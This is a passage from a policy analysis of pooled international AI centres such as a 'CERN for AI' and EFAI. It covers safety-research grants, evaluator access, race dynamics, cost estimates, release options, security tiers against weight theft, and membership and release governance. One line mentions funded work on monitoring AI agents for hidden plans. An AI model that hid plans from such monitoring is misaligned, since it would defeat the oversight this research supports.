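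Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, and hoped that its resources and international standing would attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on AI safety. They saw drawing safety researchers away from AI companies as one of the Project's two main difficulties. Researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people building it, and companies need safety experts of their own. Ho and colleagues therefore suggested letting company researchers hold a second post or an advisory role at the Project.

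Grants have attracted some newcomers to safety research. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AISI, supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Coefficient Giving has approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to set up an institute that will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on safety.

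The founders of Resolution, a non-profit research organisation launched in 2026, came from AISI and from Timaeus, a smaller non-profit. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. AISI had recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution. A new centre can therefore take scarce experts from public institutes as well as from companies.

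The founders considered joining an AI company instead, but decided against it partly because they think safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They also expect that warning the public would be easier from outside if alignment proves very difficult. These are good reasons for some experts to work independently, but doing so doesn't increase the number of experts.

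Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, sees the present spread of talent as the bigger waste. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he points out that the best safety engineer currently helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. He would bring competing companies and countries into a single project. A separate safety centre would capture only part of this benefit, because the companies would still compete for the same people.

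A public centre could probably add the most researchers by training beginners. Resolution has largely left this to others, and a private funder that wants results quickly has less reason than a government to pay for it.

### Access to frontier models

The second difficulty is getting companies to share models that researchers might copy. Ho and colleagues suggested dividing sensitive information among different teams and reviewing results internally, so that other scientists could check the work without seeing everything. Chatham House, a think tank in London, expects a safety centre to depend on companies for information about the most capable models unless the law requires companies to share it, as safety rules do in aerospace.

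Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with using voluntary access to find dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access has been under threat.

Two companies went further in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but the company can remove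 confidential information and ask for delays.

This is progress, since Ho and colleagues doubted in 2023 that companies would agree to adequate access. But the companies still decide whom to let in. The agreements are also for checking a company's safety, which is narrower than a research programme on its models. An international centre would need access for many more people, some from countries that the company or its government may not trust.

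### Getting the results used

A discovery protects people only if developers use it. If there is a 50% chance that they will use the results of the ten countries' project, the project's expected value to each country falls from 30 to 15, and the gain after paying 10 falls from 20 to 5. If the chance is less than one in three, the project isn't worth the money.

Some safety research has spread very widely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to teach AI systems what people want. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of papers on it grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and companies had a strong reason to adopt it because it made their models more useful as well as better behaved.

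This commercial success complicates the case for pooling, because a safety method spreads most easily when it also improves the product, and a better product can bring dangerous capabilities closer. If the ten countries' project speeds up dangerous AI so much that each country loses more than 20, they would be better off without it.

The Alignment Project has funded research that could have this side effect. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a more predictable way to train AI models, which could make the models easier to steer towards safe behaviour. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they will also test whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance. If it does, any developer could use it to build a more capable model at the same cost.

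Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly after checking whether its results could be misused. Brundage proposes that countries work together first on security, then on safety, and only then pool their work on capabilities. Either precaution would help, but neither can completely separate safety research from capabilities research. Tests for dangerous behaviour are less likely than new training methods to advance capabilities, because a test doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger model.

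Methods that slow a product down or make it more expensive will spread less easily. Resolution writes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Developers also differ greatly in how seriously they take safety. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Publishing another paper won't necessarily change what these companies do. A European centre might have some influence over Mistral, which got the worst score and already takes part in RAISE.

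### Pooled funds that already exist

The Alignment Project is the clearest test so far of whether pooling works for safety research. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Its members include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and several philanthropic funders. AISI received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded about 7% of them, with an average grant of around £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers.

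The fund has reached people far beyond the leading companies. It is too early to tell whether it has made AI safer, since much of the work began less than a year ago. Canada's contribution, for example, dates from February 2026. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that it supports four Canadian projects. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, has thus joined a common fund while spending its share at home, much as CGIAR's donors earmark their grants.

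Pooling hasn't raised an unusual amount of money either. ARIA, a British research agency, had already announced a £59 million programme on safe AI, more than twice the size of the international fund. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is worth $160 million, more than four times as much as the fund. Each of these funders committed more on its own than the coalition did together, unlike in the example with ten countries, where nobody can pay alone.

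Companies provide much of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's $7.5 million contribution, about a fifth of the total, as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories. The contribution is sensible, but researchers may hesitate to criticise a firm whose next contribution they need. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by pooling money from more than a dozen donors and accepting none from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees.

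The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up another pooled fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing over $5 million for work such as monitoring AI agents for hidden plans. The fund has not named any recipients since December 2025, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

The Alignment Project may not last much longer. AISI first said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it still expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund have gone to Resolution. AISI doesn't give their departure as the reason, but it probably made another round harder to organise.

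### What a permanent centre adds to grants

Grants are a cheap way to try many ideas. Researchers keep their jobs, no new building is needed, and a funder can stop paying for unproductive work. But the terms can be restrictive. AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. A university can wait for the money more easily than a new research group. Milestones also suit a planned series of tests better than research into something nobody yet understands.

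Resolution's founders ran a grant fund before choosing to build an organisation, so their reasons deserve some weight. They expect progress to come from combining different lines of research, which happens faster when people see each other regularly. Over three years, colleagues who talk every week would exchange ideas about 150 times, compared with six times for groups that do so every six months. However, some of Resolution's own researchers will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

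Security is a better reason for a permanent centre. Companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with anyone who can't protect them. Suppose adequate protection costs $5 million a year, whatever the size of the team. Ten teams would spend $50 million a year if they worked separately, but only $5 million if they shared a centre. Few grant recipients could afford such protection on their own.

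A centre can also buy computing power in bulk, but researchers don't have to share a building to use it. Nvidia has promised British academic laboratories $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The Alignment Project also gives recipients computing credits.

A standing centre needs funding that lasts for years, but funders can easily commit too much before it has hired its staff. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a useful compromise. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. It will pay well above the usual non-profit salary, but it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

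A public version would be slower to set up. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Chatham House notes that big scientific collaborations often run late and over budget, and that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest particle accelerator. An AI centre could start sooner by adding chips in stages, but its member governments would still have to agree on money, leadership and a location.

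Unlike a philanthropist, a government can pass a law requiring companies to give a centre's researchers access. Britain hasn't done this for AISI. A treaty setting up a pooled centre could commit every member to passing such a law, which might help the researchers more than a larger budget would.

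## Whether another public developer would ease or intensify competition

A公 centre would have to compete with other AI developers if it built powerful models of its own, but not if it only studied theirs for safety. Building its own models could either ease or intensify the competition between developers.

The main worry about competition is that it leaves less time for testing. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three of those months looking for dangerous behaviour and still release its model first, but a developer only two weeks ahead can't. A new rival reduces the time for testing if it narrows the leader's advantage, but could increase it by replacing several other rivals.

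### What supporters hope for

Several middle powers, including Sweden, Singapore and Spain, have already funded their own AI models. In Public AI's brief, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle complain that hardly anyone uses such models. They want the countries to merge their existing programmes into one Public AI Company, which would train the basic models. An organisation in each country would then adapt them to local needs and run them.

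Taylor and Tan think laboratories and companies that took part could shift as much as 70% of their spending on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) to adapting and distributing models.

A non-profit could also be more patient than a company. CFG expects this structure to shield a European laboratory from the pressure to "release or perish". Abecassis and colleagues, whose blueprint is for "bridge powers" (countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone), note that a partnership wouldn't have to chase short-term profit or market share. They also hope for a "race to the top", in which researchers prefer to work for a responsible developer and other developers have to act more responsibly to keep their staff.

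But CFG also urges Europe to act fast before the cost of entry becomes prohibitive, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that time is running out. Both positions make sense if the centre does its research quickly but releases models slowly. That would reduce the misuse of published models, but it wouldn't slow the development of stronger ones. Public money also comes with deadlines. Tan and his co-authors recommend clear milestones and an orderly shutdown if the company doesn't deliver. This would protect taxpayers, but staff who could lose their laboratory over a missed milestone would have a strong reason to cut corners.

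Supporters also want to stop a few American and Chinese companies from controlling AI. Other countries' dependence on these companies is already a practical problem. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes an example from June 2026. Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restrictions.

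A shared centre could give other countries another supplier and some say over what it does. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold their technology from everyone else. That is reassuring for a country that worries about being cut off, but the same disagreements could prevent the members from withholding a dangerous model.

Public funding can also strengthen the companies it was meant to challenge. Tan and his co-authors give the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used publicly funded supercomputers before AMD bought it for $665 million. EFAI also hopes to produce start-ups, and AMD is one of its founding partners.

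### Whether it would replace national programmes

Merging national programmes into a shared centre would reduce the number of frontier developers only if at least two of those programmes would otherwise have reached the frontier by themselves. Supporters of a shared centre argue that no middle power can do this alone. If they are right, a successful centre would add a frontier developer. For example, if the world has five frontier developers, and ten countries with weaker programmes pool their resources and succeed, there will be six.

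Moving money out of pretraining might not slow the spread of dangerous capabilities either. Moonshot made Kimi K3 much better at exploiting software flaws just by training the existing model further. If ten national organisations each had a strong base model and more money for later training, one of them could easily produce a model with similar abilities, perhaps while trying to build a better programming assistant.

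Airbus brought national aircraft programmes together, partly through specialisation. France took on avionics and final assembly, Germany built fuselages, Britain built wings and Spain built tail sections. A country that makes only wings can't easily go back to selling its own airliner. AI models don't divide up like this. Under Tan and his co-authors' plan, each national organisation would own its own version of the shared model, so a member that left could carry on alone with a complete product. Airbus's founders also wanted to challenge the American manufacturers, not to ease competition.

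### What governments have done so far

EFAI is too new for anyone to know whether its members will eventually drop other projects, but its founders don't plan to. The Élysée says Europe must keep supporting its existing companies and start-ups while launching EFAI.

Governments added several other programmes in 2026, including Germany's Next Frontier AI. In July, the EU opened its call for seven gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September, 19 EU countries began an industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion, according to Krempl's *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (2026). On the day of EFAI's launch, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European groups also pledged to speed up AI development. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) put the potential value of their projects at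 up to €150 billion a year.

Most of these programmes don't duplicate EFAI. The gigafactories, for example, will provide chips, and EFAI could use some of them. Next Frontier AI comes closest to duplicating it, because Germany is paying for other new laboratories while helping to found EFAI. This early evidence suggests that EFAI would add a laboratory rather than replace one.

The public statements also sound more like racing than restraint. Macron said at the close of the Paris conference that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News. He was talking about European AI in general, but the founders of EFAI haven't presented it as a way to slow anyone down.

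EFAI is probably too small to make the leading companies hurry. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster of chips. One month's rent is roughly EFAI's entire starting budget.

### The price of catching up

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has tried to work out what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost a coalition of democracies. His answer is about $500 billion over four years:

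| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
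| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres might be far off. But even a fifth of his estimated total would be many times EFAI's budget.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computer cluster $20.6 billion, and they expect the infrastructure to cost tens of billions. Much of the difference arises because they count one training run and one cluster, whereas Leicht includes years of experiments, thousands of salaries and the cost of keeping voters on board. His figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, while theirs is more useful for estimating what it might cost to get near it once.

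They also disagree about whether better methods can make up for fewer resources. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier on smaller budgets through better design. Leicht replies that the low cost figures cited for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. EFAI wants to look beyond large language models, but Leicht thinks such an approach is unlikely to succeed. If a better method exists, he expects a company with far more chips to find it.

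Computing power is the hardest gap to close. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Abecassis and colleagues. The other six G7 members had the equivalent of 79,000 between them, so even if they had pooled all their chips, the United States would have had almost 14 times as much computing power.

The centre could try to recruit many leading researchers, but it would have to persuade some of them to leave American companies. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one, but this count includes people who left home long ago and now work for American companies.

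Leicht's plan for catching up includes hiring about 3,000 technical staff, and about 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year, with most of the engineers coming from frontier laboratories. He describes such hiring as "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because new employees bring their old employers' methods with them. A centre that caught up this way would spread dangerous knowledge before it released any models.

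The American government might react more strongly than the companies. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that the project would antagonise the United States, which could respond with tariffs, reduced intelligence cooperation or limits on chip exports. He suggested that the members protect themselves by threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and raw materials that American companies need. The threat might work, but an exchange of export bans would be a much more hostile form of competition than companies trying to release better models.

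Leicht told Reed that the project probably won't happen and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. He would rather see middle powers make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain.

### Too far behind or too close

The effect on the race depends on how far behind the centre is. Suppose the leading developer has a rival two months behind it:

- If the centre is twelve months behind, the leader has no reason to hurry. The centre's members still need foreign models for the most demanding work, so it does little to reduce the concentration of power.
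- If it is three months behind, the leader's margin is still two months. Members have a good alternative, but there is now another set of powerful weights for someone to steal or publish.
- If it is one month behind, members have an even better alternative, but the leader's margin has halved.

A centre that lags behind the frontier would therefore do little to intensify the race, but it wouldn't be much use as a counterweight either. A centre near the frontier could be an effective counterweight, though it would also be one more organisation with dangerous capabilities. Better security and careful rules could reduce that risk, but the centre would still be part of the race.

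On independence, Leicht similarly sees little point in an expensive public project that is always a few months behind the best American models. He argues that it couldn't replace those models if the United States withheld them, and that countries could simply buy them if the United States kept selling them.

This argument is too simple, because a government can cut off access briefly and then restore it, as the United States did with Mythos and Fable. During the cutoff, a ministry that had built its services on one of those models would have been much better off with a slightly older model than with none. Leicht himself accepts that lagging developers weaken American leverage a little and are useful for tasks that don't require the best model. Abecassis and colleagues add that even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would attract skilled people, collect useful data and help governments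 improve public services.

Countries can already get some of this insurance by downloading an open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can restrict important uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses. They also expect security agencies to oppose future open releases as models become more dangerous. But a country that has already downloaded a model can keep running it. A lagging public centre would therefore mainly insure against other developers no longer publishing new models.

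### Four futures for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his co-authors base their advice on two variables, which are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together these produce four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. The same two variables also help to predict what a public centre would do to the race:

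| Progress | Gap | Likely effect of a public centre that builds frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | It could keep up, but would add little to what is already available |
| Slow | Large | It would have time to catch up, and would then add an actor with rare capabilities |
| Fast | Small | Its models would date quickly, and open models would spread the same capabilities anyway |
| Fast | Large | It would struggle to catch up, and success would add an actor with the most dangerous capabilities |

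In the last combination, Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has advanced systems that nobody else can easily copy, and the United States has both the incentive and the ability to restrict them. Middle powers would want their own frontier model most in this world, but an additional frontier model would also be most dangerous here.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend a different kind of protection, which is for countries to find a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others can't do without. They consider this valuable in almost every scenario. The Netherlands already has one in ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Leicht's coalition would use this sort of leverage to protect its own supply of chips. As he acknowledges, the members would then be using it for the project instead of for securing access to American models. They would also have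 less of it left to demand better safety testing.

Other researchers also favour cooperation without a race for the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't individually match the United States or China but can preserve a meaningful choice between them by acting together. That is a much easier goal than matching either country, since a buyer who can switch between two suppliers has some bargaining power over both. But it works less well in Chokepoint World, where neither supplier may be willing to sell its best product.

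Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends, among other strategies, specialising in part of the supply chain. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) proposes partnerships built on complementary strengths instead of unattainable independence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* describes middle powers as free from "a race they were never going to win". These proposals focus more on national advantage than safety, but one benefit is that they do not require another frontier developer.

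### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some AI safety campaigners think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. In their view, the version that governments might actually build is a laboratory that tries to catch up, which would do little for safety. They think a much safer version would pause private frontier development and merge the leading companies into one project, but they don't expect this to happen. They would rather see a treaty that sets "red lines", followed by an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Governments could agree on the limits first and leave the technical details to experts later.

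The argument depends on the view that a lack of enforcement harms AI safety more than a lack of research does. There is much truth in this, because a developer that ignores today's safety methods may ignore better ones too. Ministers also have limited time, and a new laboratory is more appealing to announce than an inspection regime.

EFAI's founders want independence and start-ups, so if they had abandoned the laboratory, they probably would not have given its budget to treaty inspectors. A useful treaty would also require American and Chinese consent, which could take years to get. Inspectors need to understand powerful models, and a public centre could train them, although it would also hire from the same small group of experts.

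Governments could also build a joint laboratory and work on inspections at the same time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty with a joint frontier project. The argument that a laboratory would distract from inspections is convincing against governments that present a catch-up laboratory as their main safety policy, but weaker against those that want one for other reasons and are willing to work on inspections as well.

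### Ways to avoid adding a competitor

Members could agree to give up their own frontier programmes when they join. Leicht's project would absorb the useful teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and members would commit money and infrastructure that they couldn't take back if they left. He wants these terms because he thinks a half-hearted coalition would fail, but they would also make it harder for members to run rival programmes. They wouldn't reduce the number of frontier developers, since no member has one yet.

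To do that, the project would have to include the United States or China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership with allies such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada. It would begin with a pilot, acquire chips and carry out a frontier training run. Existing frontier projects could join later, and chipmakers could sell their most advanced chips to the partnership, perhaps exclusively. If sales were exclusive, a company that stayed outside would soon fall behind.

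American companies would have strong reasons to resist a single Western project. China would still be outside it, so competition between companies might turn into competition between two blocs. The project would also concentrate power in whoever ran it, and after losing access to Mythos and Fable in June, the allies might not want the US government to run it.

Countries can also pool work that doesn't produce another frontier model. Taylor and Tan describe a coalition of laboratories and cloud providers that shares computing power to offer Apertus, the Swiss public model, free to users around the world. Users get a service that no government or company can easily take away, and nobody has to train a more dangerous model. This could be especially useful in poorer countries. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as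 affordability and access.

Middle powers could also take on testing and inspection. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million in grants for work on how middle powers can make AI safer, for example as independent evaluators or as neutral parties who check that countries are keeping an agreement. The foundation expects that the first systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China. Its advisers include Leicht and three people who co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, so interest in a joint laboratory doesn't rule out interest in these other roles.

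Finally, countries could tie a joint laboratory to a limit on development. MAGIC would have no rivals because its members would ban advanced development everywhere else. A few European countries can't impose such a ban, but they could limit their own centre. They might promise, for instance, not to train a model that is better at hacking or biology than the best one already open to everyone. This would keep the centre from introducing new dangers but also from reaching the frontier, so governments that want independence would probably refuse.

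The members could make their promise to stay below the limit conditional on the United States and China accepting inspections. But this would give the members bargaining power only if those countries believed they could build a frontier model, and EFAI's budget is far too small for that. A threat to withhold chipmaking machines would be more believable, because European companies already make them.

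## Rules on release, security and membership

A centre that stays behind the frontier can still train a model that is unusually good at something dangerous. Somebody then has to decide who may have it, but that decision has little effect if the weights have already leaked or a member country can leave with a copy.

### Ways to release a model

A centre has at least five choices, and it can combine them:

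| Choice | Who gains most | Who misses out | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone who can run or adapt the model | People without access to enough chips | Everything, permanently |
| Publish methods but keep the weights | Laboratories with enough chips to repeat the work | Users who need a finished model | The methods, which others may apply to stronger models |
| Offer a hosted service | Users with an internet connection, even if they have no chips | People offline and anyone the centre refuses | Answers, which a rival can use to train an imitation |
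| Publish after a delay | Defenders who get early access, then everyone | Everyone else until the delay ends | Weights stolen during the delay |
| Share weights with vetted members | Those members and their companies | Non-members | Any copy that a member fails to protect |

Publishing methods while withholding the weights can still be dangerous, because the methods are sometimes the more dangerous part. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give an example in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. While trying to build safer systems, MAGIC's researchers might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model. Anyone who applied that technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, even those in its member countries.

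CFG proposes three stages for its European laboratory. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for research funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and run them for customers.

Licensing is a weak point in this plan. If 15 companies receive the weights, there are 15 more copies to protect, and stealing any one of them is enough. A fixed contract like the SMTA could bind every company to the same terms, but a lawsuit can't retrieve weights once they are posted online. The hosted service is safer, but CFG thinks it could earn more than the research programmes cost, which would give the laboratory a financial reason to judge its own models too dangerous to share.

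An earlier CFG report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), recommended that the centre adapt to what other developers do. If companies publish frontier models, the centre should build on them instead of duplicating them. If evidence shows that the next generation could help somebody make a biological weapon, governments should restrict open releases and the centre should develop its own closed models. The report also suggested that a mixture of these approaches might develop.

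As of late 2026, open models can already break into simulated company networks, and Chinese companies keep publishing them. To adapt, a centre would need up-to-date tests of its own and its rivals' models, and it would need to agree limits before seeing the results. When the results are unclear, it should start with the stricter option.

### Two tiers of security

Juijn and colleagues would divide the centre's work into two tiers, using security levels developed by RAND, an American think tank:

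| Level | Whom it should stop | Attacker's rough budget | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Lower tier |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | $10,000 | Lower tier |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper tier |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | $10 million | Upper tier |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best state hackers | $1 billion | Upper tier, if later models need it |

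Most research would stay in the lower tier, where companies and universities could take part. The upper tier would contain models that exceeded a risk limit, sensitive defensive tools, and a unit that collects reports of AI threats and warns governments. The centre would store these models' weights centrally and restrict which employees could access them. It would also set decoys for intruders and occasionally test its employees' integrity.

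SL4 is probably too low for a frontier model. It is meant to withstand attacks with budgets of up to $10 million, but if a model costs €1 billion to build, a government could spend $100 million on stealing it and still save most of the money. A model that trails open models is hardly worth stealing, so a lagging centre could manage with much less protection.

Even SL3 is difficult to reach. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no AI company had reached it, and suggested that companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 might need help from their country's intelligence services. A company usually has one obvious government to ask. Help may be harder to arrange for a centre with seven member governments, because each may be reluctant to reveal its intelligence methods to the others.

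Limiting access is one of the simplest protections. Juijn and colleagues based their cost estimate on 3,000 staff. Suppose that, each year, one in every 5,000 people with access to the weights would steal them. If all 3,000 had access, the centre could expect 0.6 thefts a year:

3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6

If only 30 of the centre's 3,000 staff had access, it could expect 0.006 insider thefts a year, or about one every 167 years. The theft rate is invented, but whatever the true rate, cutting access to 1% of the staff would make insider theft about a hundred times rarer.

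Pooling makes security harder. Each partner laboratory that holds the weights needs its own guards and secure network. Staff from many countries are harder to vet because the centre has to rely on many governments' records. A hostile government may also threaten a researcher's family at home. Researchers on secondment eventually return to their employers, and CFG counts it as a benefit of membership that scientists take new techniques home. This helps when they bring back better safety tests, but it can also spread better ways to attack computers.

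Hausenloy and colleagues would put MAGIC on a single site, cut off from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. They couldn't work on similar projects elsewhere after leaving. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible, because the US military concealed the project's purpose even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the project with the British delegation, passed information about the bomb to Soviet intelligence.

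Many researchers would probably refuse to work under strict secrecy when companies offer them higher pay and more freedom. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that centralising safety research could slow it down, and they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, which would be harder to secure.

CFG proposes a more practical compromise, in which an upper tier of teams at a central site would do the sensitive research and a lower tier of partner institutions across Europe would do the rest. The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial. But a programme can produce something dangerous long after the trial, so the leaders would also need the power to move programmes to the upper tier at short notice.

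### Joining and leaving

CFG proposes that the laboratory have full and partial members. Full members would pay much more, vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would take part in less sensitive research and use products that the laboratory runs on its own servers. Both would have to meet criteria, possibly including democracy and the rule of law. An existing member would guide each applicant through joining, and major decisions about expansion could need a large majority of both the full members and the founders.

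Juijn and colleagues would also require any government seeking access to upper-tier research to meet strict cybersecurity standards. This condition is more directly useful, because a friendly democracy with poor computer security could lose the weights as easily as a careless company.

Hausenloy and colleagues would admit more countries. Every country could join MAGIC's moratorium and share its benefits, but only some might take part in the most advanced research. The two levels make sense because a ban on outside development needs many members, but research is easier to keep secret when fewer people have access to it.

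The proposals give much less detail on what happens when members leave. CFG proposes punishing misconduct by suspending a member's vote, then restricting its access to sensitive technology, and finally expelling it for offences such as passing on technology without permission. CFG's membership rules don't cover what an expelled member would keep, or what happens when a country leaves on good terms.

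A departing member will always keep what the centre has published and what its own scientists remember. The centre can cut off a hosted service in minutes, but it can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file. If the main data centre is in the departing country, the other members may lose access to their own computers.

A centre could avoid much of this by never giving members the weights of its most dangerous models. It could also end access to those models on the day a country announces its departure. CGIAR's year of notice would be far too long, since a country could spend it collecting everything it wanted.

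This protection conflicts with one of the main reasons for joining. Abecassis and colleagues present guaranteed access to AI as a benefit of their partnership. A member with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model whatever the others decide, but it can also leak or publish them. The weights are safer if members only get accounts on the partnership's servers, but each member then depends on its partners instead of an American company. A reasonable compromise would be to let members keep the weights of any model that open models have already matched.

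### Who should decide

A donor council has a claim to decide on releases, because its members pay for the research and answer to voters. But its members would probably bargain over national interests. Whatever the tests show, a government whose companies want a free model may vote to publish it, and one that sees a military use may vote to withhold it.

A board of scientists would understand the model better than ministers do, but it would probably lean towards publication because its members' careers and reputations have depended on publishing. Researchers who can build a model may also know little about how criminals would use it.

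An independent safety body would be biased towards withholding models, because people would blame it if a model it approved caused a disaster, but few would notice the benefits they lost when it withheld a useful one. The body could also lose its independence if the centre controls its budget or decides which test results it sees.

Too much caution is the easiest of these likely failures to correct, because the centre can still publish the model later. The safety body should therefore be able to block releases of highly capable models. It should have to publish its reasons, as far as security allows, and review each decision by a fixed date. Donors could set the general limits but not overrule decisions on particular models.

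CFG would instead have a board of independent experts advise on releases and audit the laboratory's security, while a board of government representatives would appoint the experts and approve important releases. CFG describes the experts' role as advisory, so a large enough majority of governments could probably release a model against their advice. The size of that majority and the risk limits are still undecided.

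CFG has a good answer to the problem of rules becoming outdated. Members would agree beforehand that certain advances in AI automatically trigger stricter oversight, so they wouldn't have to negotiate new rules during an emergency. CFG also recommends protecting whistleblowers and disclosing what models can do while they are still in training, which would help if the laboratory's managers kept bad news from the governments.

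*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would let regulators require developers to show that a training run is acceptably safe before it begins. After independent tests, regulators could also block the release of a high-risk model, or require more tests and changes to the model. An advantage of this approach is that public and private developers would follow the same rules. The members of a pooled centre would first have to agree on whose regulator would oversee it.

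### What EFAI has decided

No release policy, security standard or exit rule for EFAI appears to be public yet, which isn't surprising for such a new project. The promise of open science in the Élysée's press release doesn't settle whether EFAI will publish model weights.

The planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). According to the European Commission, member states hold most of the votes in an EDIC, so companies such as AMD couldn't outvote the governments. The founders can write their own rules on voting, contributions and governing bodies, so they could create a safety body with real power.

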